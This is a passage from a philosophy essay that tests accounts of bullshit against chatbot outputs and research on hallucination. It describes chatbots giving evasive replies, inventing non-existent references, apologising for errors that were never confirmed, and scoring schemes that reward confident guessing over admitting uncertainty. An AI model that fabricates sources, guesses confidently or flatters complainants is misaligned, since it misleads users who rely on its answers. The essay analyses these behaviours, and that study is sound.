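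Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test, which is whether a speaker's reason for speaking would change with her belief, does not classify the politician as a bullshitter either. She would not say that there are many things to consider if she believed that there was only one and that a journalist could show this. Carson calls both her and the teacher with the story about the carols bullshitters, but of the two, only the teacher fails to be guided by the truth.

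### When intuitions differ

Jörg Meibauer instead denies that Carson's examples are bullshit. In *Aspects of a theory of bullshit* (2016), he defines bullshit as insincere assertion by a speaker who has a loose concern for the truth, does not want the audience to notice this, and expresses more certainty than is adequate. The politician has no loose concern for the truth of her remarks, and she expresses no more certainty than she is entitled to when she says that many factors matter.

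Cova reports that Meibauer excludes the examples because the speakers are not indifferent to truth. That reason alone would be circular, since it uses the disputed definition to reject the evidence against it. But Meibauer also has another way to classify the examples. He argues, and Briciu agrees, that evasive answers flout Grice's maxim of Relation, which tells speakers to be relevant. To flout a maxim is to break it openly, so that the audience looks for a reason. In Grice's example, someone remarks that Mrs X is an old bag, and the other person replies that the weather has been delightful this summer, which everyone understands as a refusal to discuss Mrs X.

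The politician breaks the maxim quietly, which on Grice's view is uncooperative in a way that flouting need not be. Her speech works best on voters who don't notice that it is irrelevant, whereas the remark about the weather works because the listener does notice. Meibauer is right that evasion is a wider category than bullshit, since an open refusal to answer is evasive and hardly anyone would call it bullshit. But he has not shown that disguised evasion isn't bullshit.

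Briciu thinks some of these disputes may never end. Philosophers test their definitions against judgments about examples, and here they disagree about the examples, so they have no agreed evidence that an account must fit. He suggests choosing between accounts partly by what else they explain, and allows that bullshit may not be a single phenomenon.

Carson's example of the evasive politician does not decisively refute Frankfurt's account, because a defender of the account can consistently deny that the politician is bullshitting. But the defender then has to explain why so many people call evasive politicians bullshitters. Briciu makes the same demand of Stokke and Fallis, whose account excludes sincere believers in pseudoscience. He asks why ordinary speakers would be wrong to call those believers' claims bullshit. Briciu's own account excludes evasive answers, so he has to meet the same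 demand. If no explanation is available, Frankfurt's account may still correctly describe one kind of bullshit, but not the essence of everything people use the word for.

### True sentences from a machine

The evasive reply about the job-subsidy policy in the sample outputs is like the politician's speech without the patriotic phrases. A model successfully trained never to produce a false sentence could still produce this reply. If developers scored each sentence separately for truth, the reply would get full marks, while a plain "yes" or "no" would risk a penalty. Such training might even encourage evasion, since general remarks about labour markets are less likely to be marked false than a verdict on one policy.

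A better reply doesn't have to give a verdict. "Economists have studied the policy and disagree about whether it worked" would, if true, tell the user that the question is unsettled. "I don't know" would at least be an honest response. Like the student's paragraph about the Weimar Republic, the evasive reply neither informs the reader about the question nor responds to it honestly.

The people in Carson's examples also have motives. The politician evades the question to keep votes, and the student evades it because he has nothing to say and wants marks. If the chatbot's reply is evasive bullshit in the same sense, someone or something must have had a reason to avoid the question.

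The motive might be the model's own, but then the model would have to be trying to avoid the question, perhaps to withhold an answer or to hide that it has none. The reply alone is poor evidence of such an aim, because writing about public policy is full of remarks like these, and a system with no aims could reproduce them.

The motive might instead belong to the developers. A company could train its chatbot to avoid verdicts on government policy because it does not want to lose customers on either side, which is very close to the politician's reason. The chatbot would then resemble a press officer who reads out a statement his colleagues wrote to evade a question, without knowing why they wrote it that way. We could reasonably call the statement evasive and blame the colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the colleagues knew the question, while the developers had only a general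 policy and never saw what the user asked.

There may also be no motive at all for leaving the question unanswered. Human raters might have scored balanced-sounding replies higher because they liked balance, and the model might have learned to produce such replies whether or not they answered the question. If evasive bullshit requires an evasive aim, the reply in this case is not evasive bullshit, although the user learns as little from it as voters learn from the politician's answer. Anyone who still wants to call it bullshit has to appeal to its failure to address the question, which a reader can check without knowing the aims of the model or its developers.

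## Stokke and Fallis on indifference toward inquiry

In 2017 Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis defined bullshitting in terms of the question a speaker is answering, or pretending to answer. They wanted to include speakers like Carson's politician while keeping Frankfurt's idea that bullshitters are indifferent to something, which in their definition is inquiry.

### How a conversation makes progress

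The account relies on a model of conversation from linguistics and the philosophy of language. People in a conversation jointly accept certain propositions, which make up the common ground. If someone says that the museum is closed on Mondays and nobody objects, that proposition enters the common ground, and the next speaker can suggest going on Tuesday without explaining why. People can accept a proposition for the purposes of the conversation without believing it. A couple planning a picnic may both assume that it will stay dry, though neither is confident that it will.

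Stokke and Fallis, as quoted by Cova, define inquiry as the "cooperative project of incremental accumulation of true information". The word "true" distinguishes inquiry from agreement. Two people who persuade each other of a false belief have added to their common ground, but they know no more about the world.

People in a conversation usually pursue this project through smaller inquiries, one question at a time. Stokke and Fallis use the linguist Craige Roberts's idea of a question under discussion, a question the participants are trying to answer at a given point, such as when the bus leaves or whether John has done his homework.

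A question has a range of possible answers. "Has John done his homework?" has two, while "When does the bus leave?" has as many as there are departure times. A complete answer picks one, and a partial answer such as "not before six" rules some out. In Roberts's theory, speakers can work on a large question by asking smaller ones. Someone who wants to know whether John is ready for his exam may first ask about the homework. So a remark that rules out no answers to the main question may still be a step towards answering it, and we can't call it irrelevant until we see what comes next.

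### The definition

Let *q* be a question under discussion and *p* a proposition. According to Stokke and Fallis, a speaker is bullshitting relative to *q* if and only if:

- she contributes *p* as an answer to *q*;
- she is not concerned that *p* be an answer to *q* which, on her evidence, is true; and
- she is not concerned that *p* be an answer to *q* which, on her evidence, is false.

To contribute *p* as an answer, the speaker has to put it forward in response to *q*. A politician who says "I won't discuss future nominations" offers no answer, so she isn't bullshitting, even if she is being evasive. It must be enough that the speaker offers *p* where an answer belongs, because if *p* had to actually answer *q*, nobody could bullshit by changing the subject.

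An honest speaker wants *p* to be true, as far as she can tell, and wants it to answer *q*. The concern with truth combines both, so someone who makes sure that *p* is true but doesn't care whether it answers *q* lacks that concern.

The definition mentions the speaker's evidence, and not simply the truth, because people who make honest mistakes aren't bullshitting. The doctor who must guess between two diagnoses isn't bullshitting either, provided she would follow the evidence as soon as it favoured one of them. The last condition excludes speakers who want to give a false answer. Unlike Frankfurt's account, the definition has no concealment condition, so it can include Carson's student, who pads his exam answer knowing that the examiner will see through it.

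Suppose a woman at a bus stop asks a stranger when the next bus to the hospital leaves. Their common ground includes that there is such a bus and that she wants to catch it. The stranger says, "Ten past four." The verdict depends on why he says it:

- He read the time on the timetable and wants to help. He is answering honestly, even if the timetable is out of date.
- He knows that the bus leaves at four and wants her to miss it. He is lying, and he isn't bullshitting, because he is concerned that his answer be false.
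- He has no idea, and names the first time that comes into his head because he wants to seem like a local. He is bullshitting, even if the bus does leave at ten past four.

Suppose instead he says that the buses on this route are very reliable. He knows this is true, but it doesn't rule out any departure time, and he says it only to seem helpful. By the definition, he is bullshitting here too. He would not have been bullshitting if he had said "Sorry, I don't know".

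Carson's politician resembles the stranger who praises the buses. The journalist asks whether the politician would be willing to nominate supporters of *Roe*, and she replies that there are many things to consider, which supports neither a yes nor a no. She cares whether her reply is true but not whether it answers the question, so she is bullshitting under the definition.

Fallis's 2015 definition had trouble with a speaker who wants the inquiry to go nowhere, because she cares very much about that outcome. The 2017 definition avoids the problem by listing only two concerns that would keep her from counting as a bullshitter, and wanting to keep the question open is neither of them. But "indifference toward inquiry" is then a misleading name for her attitude, since she is hostile to this particular inquiry.

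### Why most liars are not bullshitting

The man who wants the woman to miss her bus needs his answer to be false, but most liars don't need what they say to be false. For example, Louise tells Tom that it always rains in Chicago so that he will buy an umbrella, and she would be delighted if that were true.

Stokke and Fallis explain their 2017 view of such cases by pointing to an ambiguity in the sentence "Louise wants to answer the question with something she believes to be false". The sentence is false if it means that she wants to give a false answer, but true if it means that she wants to give a particular answer, which she believes to be false. They took her wanting a particular answer to distinguish her from a bullshitter. Louise opens an inquiry into the weather in Chicago and tries to get it to reach that answer. The orator who tells the story of Washington and the cherry tree isn't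 interested in answering any question about Washington, and would be satisfied with any story that made her look patriotic.

This result is hard to get from the definition. In the ordinary sense of "concerned", Louise is concerned neither that her answer be true nor that it be false, so she would count as bullshitting, along with almost every other liar. To exclude her, we have to say that a speaker has the relevant concern whenever she is set on a particular answer that her evidence suggests is false.

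If we read the condition about truth in the same way, it excuses too many people. Suppose another saleswoman believes that it always rains in Chicago, but would have said so whatever she believed. She is set on an answer that her evidence suggests is true, so on this reading she isn't bullshitting. Only a saleswoman with no evidence about the weather would be. Yet Frankfurt thought that advertisers who don't care about the truth are bullshitting even when they know the facts. The 2017 account handles evasion well, but it has to either count most liars as bullshitters or excuse many of Frankfurt's central cases. Stokke and Fallis reconsidered Louise in 2025.

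### The exam answer and the man who is always fine

Cova objects that the definition includes people who are plainly not bullshitting. In one of his examples, a student takes an exam on a philosopher. The student has heard that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation, but he doesn't look into it or care who is right. He writes what the teacher wants to read. He doesn't care whether his answer fits his evidence or conflicts with it, so the definition counts him as bullshitting, which Cova finds very strange.

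As Cova notes, if Stokke and Fallis said that an exam is not an inquiry, they could no longer count Carson's student as a bullshitter, even though his case was one they wanted to explain.

An exam is better described as an inquiry into a different question. Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025) observe in *Is this a bullshit question?* that a teacher who asks a question she already knows the answer to is inviting the student to show what he knows, not requesting information. The question under discussion is then something like "What have you learned about this philosopher?", and Cova's student answers it accurately by setting out the interpretation he learned in class. Carson's student does not answer it, because the true answer is "very little" and he writes his paragraph to avoid giving it.

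The same reply covers another of Cova's examples, a creationist who gives the expected answers in a biology exam without believing them. But it means that whether an answer is bullshit depends on what students are asked to do. If Cova's student were told to assess his teacher's interpretation, his answer would be bullshit. That seems right, because he would be pretending to have weighed objections he had ignored.

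Cova's other example is Bob, whose illness gives him some very good days and some very bad ones. Worried people keep asking how he is, and he has grown tired of answering seriously, so he always says "fine" without thinking. The definition implies that Bob is bullshitting, and Cova adds that it implies the same about anyone who says "fine" automatically.

The extension to everyone is easy to argue against. "How are you?" is often only a greeting, and neither person treats the reply as information. If a colleague says "fine" in the corridor and mentions ten minutes later that she has had an awful week, nobody accuses her of contradicting herself. Her "fine" never entered the common ground, because no question was under discussion.

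This does not help with Bob, since his friends really want to know how he is. In his case, the best reply is to accept that his answer is bullshit. A friend could naturally say, "Don't bullshit me, how are you really?" The definition does not say that bullshitting is always wrong, though we may hesitate to call his answer bullshit because the word sounds like a reproach, and a sick man who is tired of discussing his health doesn't deserve one.

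### Questions and apologies

Speakers can add to the common ground without asserting anything, so the account can apply to more than assertions. In *Bullshit Questions*, Whitcomb imagines someone who hears that Billy is a good philosophy student and, after a long pause, replies that Billy's written work has good penmanship. The speaker may care whether this is true, but he also implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. If he doesn't care whether the implication is true, his remark is bullshit by implication. He could have done the same thing by asking, "Have you seen how good his penmanship is?"

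A question can also put forward a claim by presupposing it. In another of Whitcomb's examples, two people are discussing whether the queen stole the tarts, and one of them, who is just enjoying the banter, asks how come the tarts aren't stolen after all. His question presupposes that nobody stole them, and he doesn't care whether that is true. Stokke and Fallis's definition can cover this case as it stands, because it requires the speaker to contribute an answer but not to assert it.

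Whitcomb thinks that other questions are bullshit because of the asker's attitude to the reply. For example, a philosopher might ask a question after a talk only to appear clever, without caring whether the speaker's answer is true, or even what it is. Another man asks what you do for a living so that he can have the next turn to talk. Both are clearly indifferent to inquiry, but the 2017 definition does not apply to them because neither contributes an answer to a question. As Robinson and colleagues point out, Stokke and Fallis built their account around questions without considering that a question might itself be bullshit.

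One of Whitcomb's arguments for including these cases concerns hypocrisy. Suppose that Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator takes questions after his speech, learns the next day that the questioners did not care whether his answers were true, and berates them for it. Whitcomb suggests that the orator is a hypocrite because he had been bullshitting too. Whitcomb admits that this is disputable, since the orator might be a hypocrite simply because he is complaining about insincerity after being insincere himself, and many insincere people aren't bullshitters.

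Still, the definition is easy to extend to questions. We could say that someone bullshits by asking *q* if she does not care whether anyone answers it truly. This includes the philosopher who wants to appear clever but excludes the teacher who already knows the answer, because the teacher cares whether the student gets it right.

Apologies are a harder case. *Chatbot apologies* argues that an apology can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate, so it makes no sense to accuse someone of not caring whether her apology is true. But an apology normally depends on a claim about what happened. In October 2024 a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that one of its earlier answers was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and offered to "provide the correct information this time". The first phrase expresses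 only sympathy, but "this time" presupposes that the earlier answer was wrong, and nothing in the conversation confirmed that.

According to the same paper, chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. The paper draws on Kenny Easwaran's work to suggest that an apology might be a kind of bullshit if it is made with indifference to the "moral record", the facts about who wronged whom. This fits well with Stokke and Fallis's account, because if it is an open question whether the earlier answer was wrong, the apology answers "yes" by presupposing that it was.

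However, an apology has to do more than state the facts correctly. Someone may describe exactly what she did wrong but feel no regret and have no plan to behave differently. She has added only truths to the common ground, yet her apology is hollow. *Chatbot apologies* therefore describes a further fault, indifference to "performative success or failure", meaning whether the words succeed as an apology. An account based on inquiry can explain what is wrong with the claims an apology makes, but it cannot explain what is wrong with an insincere apology.

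### What a reader can check

A user who has only the transcript of a chatbot conversation can apply part of the 2017 definition. She can see whether the reply answers her question, and she can usually identify that question more easily than in spoken conversation because she typed it.

The evasive reply about the job-subsidy policy has the form of an answer but does not even partially answer whether the policy reduced unemployment. Its remarks are all compatible with both "yes" and "no". They could have been steps towards an answer if the reply had gone on to separate the policy's effect from other causes of unemployment.

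The reply about the Berlin Wall gives a complete answer. The list of non-existent references also gives a complete answer, even though it is false, if we treat the user's request as the question "Which five articles deal with homework and exam results?"

The inflated summary partly answers the question of what the note says. The user can learn from "a strategic realignment of the team's temporal commitments" that something about the schedule has changed, but not that the meeting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. That would be enough if the user only needed to know whether anything had changed. The verdict therefore depends on how much detail the question called for, and people may disagree about that.

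The line about attention is difficult to classify because the definition assumes that the speaker contributes some proposition *p*. The line is phrased as an answer to "What is attention?", but it is unclear what it would rule out. If it expresses no proposition, the definition does not apply to it.

The transcript does not show whether the producer cared about giving a true answer or a false one. As Fisher notes, this account also assumes that bullshitters have mental states. It therefore faces the same difficulty with language models as Frankfurt's indifference condition. If a model has no concerns, every answer it contributes is bullshit, unless only something capable of concern can contribute an answer, in which case none of its output is bullshit.

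It is also unclear what a model's evidence would be. It might be the text in the current conversation, including any web pages returned by a search. It might be the training text, although the model cannot look anything up there. Or it might be whatever information about the world the trained model retains. These can conflict, for example when a search returns an outdated page with the wrong opening hours for a museum but most of the training text gave the right ones. An answer that follows the page then fits some of the model's evidence and contradicts the rest. A user who can see the search results can compare the answer with them, but she cannot inspect the training text or the inside of the model.

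If we drop the conditions about concern and evidence, the remaining test is whether a text has the form of an answer to the question under discussion but doesn't answer it. This output-based test needs a qualification, because some questions shouldn't be answered as asked. Robinson and colleagues discuss a scene in the film *My Cousin Vinny* in which a prosecutor tests an expert witness by asking for the correct ignition timing on a 1955 Chevrolet with a particular engine. The witness calls it a bullshit question and explains that Chevrolet did not make that engine in 1955. Her reply is better than any ignition timing would have been. Likewise, a chatbot's reply should not count as bullshit if it corrects a false assumption in the user's question.

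With that qualification, the evasive reply fails the test, and the correct answer about the Berlin Wall passes. In human cases, the test is stricter than Stokke and Fallis intended. The nervous candidate who mishears the journalist and talks in good faith about what makes a good judge isn't bullshitting, but her answer fails the test. We can accept that if we are judging only the text.

Its more serious problem is that it doesn't count the non-existent references as bullshit, because they answer the user's question. Yet they are the clearest case of bullshit among the five replies. Requiring the answer to be true would correct this, but it would also count as bullshit the answer of the stranger who read out the wrong time from an old timetable. He had some evidence for what he said, unlike the model when it invented the list.

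## Accounts based on carelessness about evidence

Three philosophers define bullshit by carelessness about evidence rather than indifference to truth, because they think people who sincerely want to tell the truth can still talk bullshit.

### Sincere speakers who should have known better

*Bullshit Advertising* (Johnson, 2010) discusses a student who hands in an extremely confused essay. She cares about truth, since she can't get a good grade unless what she writes is true or could pass for true, yet her teacher calls the essay bullshit. He would take that back if he came to believe it was the best she could do. Johnson calls such work "culpably confused" bullshit. He finds the same fault in many advocates of teaching Intelligent Design in schools as an equal competitor to evolutionary theory. They believe what they say, but they care more about keeping a religiously orthodox view than about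 finding out whether it is true.

Johnson wants a single definition that covers these speakers and Frankfurt's orator. On his account, a person is bullshitting exactly when:

- he asserts a proposition, explicitly or by implication;
- in asserting it, or earlier in coming to accept it, he puts a competing interest ahead of any impartial interest in what is true;
- nothing excuses his doing so; and
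- if he asserts the proposition explicitly, he does not believe that it is false.

The words "coming to accept it" include the advocate of Intelligent Design, who is sincere when he speaks but was not impartial when he formed his view. The word "competing" excludes a scientist like Cova's, whose wish for fame gives him a reason to get things right. Johnson illustrates the third condition with an imagined case in which captors force kidnapped journalists at gunpoint to say that a verse of the Koran is true, without knowing what it says. The journalists put survival ahead of truth, but nobody would call that bullshitting. The last condition distinguishes bullshit from lying.

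Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, does not require a bullshitter to have a competing interest. He argues that someone can care whether her statements are true and still be careless in making them. His main example is astrology. Some astrologers are frauds and others believe in their horoscopes, but astrology seems to be bullshit in both cases. Moberger therefore defines bullshit as a culpable lack of "epistemic conscientiousness", which is roughly the habit of being humble, honest and discerning about the reasons for one's claims.

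Nearly everyone is sometimes careless about evidence, so Moberger requires a minimum degree of carelessness, which he doesn't think anyone can specify precisely. As a rule of thumb, he suggests looking for systematic fallacies, such as citing only the favourable evidence or attacking a caricature of the opposing view. A scientist who fabricates data is not bullshitting by this definition. He may be an excellent judge of evidence, and his fault is a moral one, that he deceives people.

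Johnson's and Moberger's definitions can differ on whether a believer with nothing at stake is bullshitting. Suppose a woman believes a horoscope and repeats it, and has never wondered how anyone would test horoscopes. If no other interest competed with her interest in the truth, she isn't bullshitting by Johnson's definition, but she may be by Moberger's.

### From truth to evidence, and from attitude to omission

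Briciu departs from Frankfurt in two steps. He first replaces carelessness about truth with carelessness about evidence. His examples are speakers who care about being right but have no grounds for what they say. One trusts his gut over the consensus of experts. Another, Lisa, is so excited about a fishing trip to a lake she knows nothing about that she tells her friends the fishing there is outstanding.

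Briciu then replaces indifference with carelessness. His examples include a parent who researches a vaccine on the internet instead of asking her doctor, and then tells people that vaccines cause autism. She went looking for evidence, so she is not indifferent to it, but she doesn't know what good medical evidence is. He also uses Michael Wreen's example of a man who spends years developing a system for beating casinos and lectures about it. The man sincerely believes the system is flawless, although it is full of silly mistakes.

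Following the philosopher Alan White, Briciu says that indifference is an attitude, while carelessness is a failure to take care of something one ought to. For example, a man may care very much about not infecting others with a virus and still neglect the proper precautions. Briciu holds that a speaker who states or implies *p* is bullshitting if and only if she is careless toward the evidence for *p*.

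Briciu connects this with Grice's maxim that speakers should not say what they lack adequate evidence for. What counts as adequate depends on the subject and the standards of the conversation, not on the speaker's opinion. A report in a reliable newspaper is enough for recounting a quarrel between two political parties, but not for judging a scientific hypothesis. A speaker with weaker evidence can say so by adding "perhaps" or "reportedly".

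The casino case shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose the man did his best but wasn't good enough at mathematics. He put nothing ahead of the truth, so by Johnson's definition he is not bullshitting. His failure was arguably not culpable, so Moberger could excuse him too. Briciu calls him a bullshitter because he is massively careless with the evidence, whatever his motives.

### The viewer of two documentaries

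Cova objects that definitions of this kind are too broad. He imagines John, who generally trusts television documentaries. In one version of the story, John watches a documentary claiming that homeopathy can cure cancer. In the other, he watches one explaining that homeopathy does not work. Either way, he believes what he hears and repeats it in conversation without checking. Although he takes the same care in both cases, it seems right to say that he is spouting bullshit when he says that homeopathy cures cancer, but strange to say so when he says that it doesn't work.

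One could accept that both remarks are bullshit. Cova objects that most people pick up and share most of their beliefs as John does, so most of what anyone says would be bullshit. Cova adds that bullshit would be unrecognisable, because a listener can't tell whether someone believes in evolution after careful study or because of a documentary. The first objection is more serious than the second, which is weak because we often can't recognise a lie without knowing what the speaker believes, yet the concept of lying is still useful.

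Johnson could answer that John isn't bullshitting in either case, because trusting a documentary does not put another interest ahead of the truth. In a note, he says that a five-year-old who repeats her parents' "bullshit beliefs" to her kindergarten class is not thereby a bullshitter. John may likewise pass on bullshit innocently, and the bullshitters would be the film-makers, if they put ratings ahead of accuracy. This fits how people talk, since we can tell a friend that what he heard is bullshit without accusing him of anything. But John is an adult who could have checked. Johnson's confused student presumably has a competing interest in doing less work, and if that interest counts for her, it could count for John in both cases.

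Moberger could excuse John both times by saying that repeating one documentary is not the systematic bad reasoning his definition requires. He can't use the difference between the two claims to excuse John only once, because he holds that content does not determine whether a claim is bullshit. In one of his examples, members of a self-help cult dogmatically accept claims about psychology, unaware that professionals accept the same claims on good grounds. The claims are bullshit when the cult makes them but not when the professionals do.

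Briciu can more easily treat John's remarks differently. A documentary that follows the research might be adequate evidence for a casual remark, but one that promotes a fake cure is not, even if John thinks it is. However, the difference is then in the quality of John's evidence, not in his care, which was the same both times. To keep this explanation, Briciu would have to say that bullshit is speaking without adequate evidence. A careful speaker whose source turned out to be bad could then be bullshitting too.

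### Whether carelessness needs a mind

When we call something careless, we may be describing an attitude, a breach of duty or a procedure.

A careless speaker could check what she says but doesn't bother. Moberger and Johnson both require the speaker to have abilities of this sort. Moberger says that the incoherent talk of someone in acute psychosis is not bullshit, because that person temporarily cannot respond to reasons. Johnson requires a speaker who is capable of caring about the truth. So neither account applies to a language model unless the model has these abilities, and showing that it does is no easier than showing that it is indifferent to truth.

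A person can breach a duty without having any particular attitude. A driver who forgets to check his mirror is careless even if he cares deeply about safety. But only someone who has a duty can breach it. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high has not neglected anything, though the person who calibrated it may have.

With a chatbot, the duty may belong to the people who build or deploy it. Johnson reasons similarly about a company that keeps a caller waiting for twenty minutes while playing a recording that says his call is important. Johnson thinks nobody there is deliberately lying, but the company cares only about the impression the message makes, so he blames the company and not the recording. Similarly, a university library would be careless if it offered students a chatbot for finding articles, knowing that the chatbot often invented them. A general notice that the chatbot makes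 mistakes would help only a little, because it doesn't identify which references to doubt, as "I have not checked this one" would. If carelessness means a breach of duty, though, two identical lists of references could receive different verdicts because one company had tested its chatbot responsibly and the other hadn't.

A procedure is careless if it falls short of the standard for its task. For example, if a laboratory machine reports blood-test results without first running a control sample, the procedure is careless even though the machine is not lazy and has no obligations. This is the only sense of the word that applies to a language model without further assumptions about its mind or about who is responsible for it. Briciu's requirement that evidence be adequate for the subject and the conversation can provide the standard.

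Researchers already measure something close to carelessness about evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes a measure of honesty about knowledge, which its subtitle describes as "fully behavioral, non-cognitive". Some of the questions are about fabricated things, and others are about events after the model's training data ends. The measure combines how well a model abstains from answering, whether it hallucinates, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer.

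Judging the procedure alone creates a problem in human cases. Someone in acute psychosis also forms his claims by an unreliable procedure, so his ramblings would count as bullshit. Moberger suggests in a note that, in ordinary usage, a person may produce bullshit without bullshitting, so we could call what the man says bullshit without accusing him. But Johnson thinks it would sound wrong even to say "What he just said is bullshit" while walking past him.

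### How scoring encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can produce a procedure that falls below such a standard. It compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a student who wants marks should always guess.

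Most tests of language models give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that correctly indicates when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar but always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher on these tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that are scored this way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training also favors guessing if it rewards only correct answers.

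OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

If we count only right answers, o4-mini ranks first. But OpenAI also says that indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong, and o4-mini clearly fell short of that standard. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, proposes in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a right answer should earn one point, an expression of uncertainty zero, and a wrong answer a negative score. If a wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

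More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model should answer only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of three points, it should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A fixed penalty sets the same standard for every conversation, whereas on Briciu's view the standard should vary, because a guess that is acceptable in a pub quiz is not acceptable in a pharmacy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to answer or decline according to a confidence level given in the request. It notes that an earlier method, according to its developers, failed to produce different behaviour at different levels.

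Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of many of these errors to the initial training on text, not to scoring. They use a language model to test whether statements are valid, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate will be at least roughly twice the rate at which this test misclassifies statements. The test does badly on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

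A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, so the carelessness lies in answering confidently without the information, rather than in lacking it. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Because the answers varied, we can call them guesses without assuming that the model felt unsure.

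This criticism differs from the claim in *The Polite Liar* that a system is bullshitting if its training rewards do not depend on truth. Rewards for correct answers do depend on truth, but they still encourage guessing.

### The invented references and the lucky guess

Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. The non-existent references in the sample outputs are the same kind of error. A reasonable standard for a list of references is that each article appears in a catalogue or another reliable source, or that the reply warns the user that the list is unchecked. The procedure that produced the list met neither condition, so the list is bullshit if carelessness is a matter of procedure. If the model had copied the five articles from a normally reliable database that contained some fake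 entries, the list would have been an honest mistake, like the time from the old timetable.

The correct answer about the Berlin Wall isn't bullshit if the model reliably gives the right date for well-documented events and expresses uncertainty about obscure ones, because its procedure then meets the standard. Applying this standard distinguishes the two replies, as Wyatt's test requires, without assuming that the model has beliefs or concerns.

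The result depends on how we describe the procedure. "Predicting the next word" covers both replies, while "answering questions about the Berlin Wall" is so narrow that we learn little from it except whether the model gets that one date right. A description in between, such as "giving the dates of famous events", seems about right, but it is hard to say why. Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have no agreed solution.

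Suppose a weaker model gives 9 November 1989 on one attempt, 10 November 1989 on the next and 3 October 1990 on a third. A user who asks only once happens to get the right date. The reply she receives matches the sample output word for word, and an encyclopaedia confirms it, but the model could easily have given her a wrong date with the same confidence. Judged by the procedure that produced it, the reply is bullshit even though it is correct, just as a man who trusts his gut is bullshitting even when he turns out to be right.

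The user could ask again to see whether the date changes, but a consistent answer may still be wrong, since a model can repeat a common misconception, much as John repeats his documentary. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore warns that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. To find out whether the correct answer she got was a guess, she would need to know how the model performs on similar questions, which she can't learn from the reply.

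## Replacing the speaker's attitude when the speaker is a language model

A process-based account can avoid assuming that the model has a mind. One way is to judge the model by whether its procedure meets a standard. Other writers replace the speaker's attitude with a mere absence of concern, a missing check, the rewards used in training, a measured gap between belief and claim, or the attitude of a person connected with the text.

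A good substitute for the speaker's attitude should distinguish a pocket calculator from a program like the New Age Bullshit Generator. The calculator shows 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, and nobody thinks it is bullshitting. The generator strings words together at random, and if any machine produces bullshit, it does. A good substitute should also allow that a language model could, at least in principle, avoid bullshitting.

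### Soft bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. Pascal's remark about the run-over dog would be soft bullshit. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that Frankfurt sometimes seems to have one kind in mind and sometimes the other.

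"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, meaning that it produces text without concern for the truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they are the ones its design suggests, and its designers aimed for text that sounds human rather than text that is accurate. Its many true sentences don't count against this, since human bullshitters also say true things when these are convincing.

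The phrase "at least a soft bullshitter" is slightly misleading, because soft bullshit excludes the intention to mislead. The argument could show only that the output is bullshit of one kind or the other. The argument's claim about design is more plausible for a system trained only to continue text than for one also rewarded for correct answers. Its claim about a model without intentions doesn't depend on training, so on that view such a model would produce bullshit however accurate it became.

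As Fisher explains, Hicks and colleagues use "indifferent" to mean merely lacking an attitude towards the truth. Calculators and speaking clocks lack one too, so this usage risks counting them as bullshitters. Hicks and colleagues see this risk and accept that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, but they reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts. But a calculator also produces output, and its answer to a sum is true or false. They add that ChatGPT's design makes it good at convincing people. This distinguishes it from a calculator, but the difference lies in what the designers wanted, since both machines lack concern for the truth.

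Fisher also objects that, on the standard view, a speaker can say something only if she has the right kind of intentions. The wind in the trees doesn't say "shhh", and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anyone. If a model has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. A defender could answer that an English sentence has a conventional meaning no matter what produced it. Fisher allows that we sometimes use "say" in this way, but points out that Hicks and colleagues accuse the model of an activity, so they need a speaker as well as a meaningful sentence.

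David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan objected in 2025 that accusing a model of bullshitting treats it as if it were a person. They argued that we criticise a human bullshitter for lacking a concern for the truth that he could have had, and that a model that could never have had that concern isn't failing in the same way. This objection is awkward for Hicks and colleagues, who reject the word "hallucination" partly because it makes models sound human.

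Those who call language models indifferent to the truth can reply that they attribute nothing to the model and only deny that it has a certain concern. Humphries makes this argument when he says that models are soft bullshitters because, by definition, they cannot care about the truth. But "indifferent" then means very little, because it applies to anything that cannot care about the truth, including a parked car.

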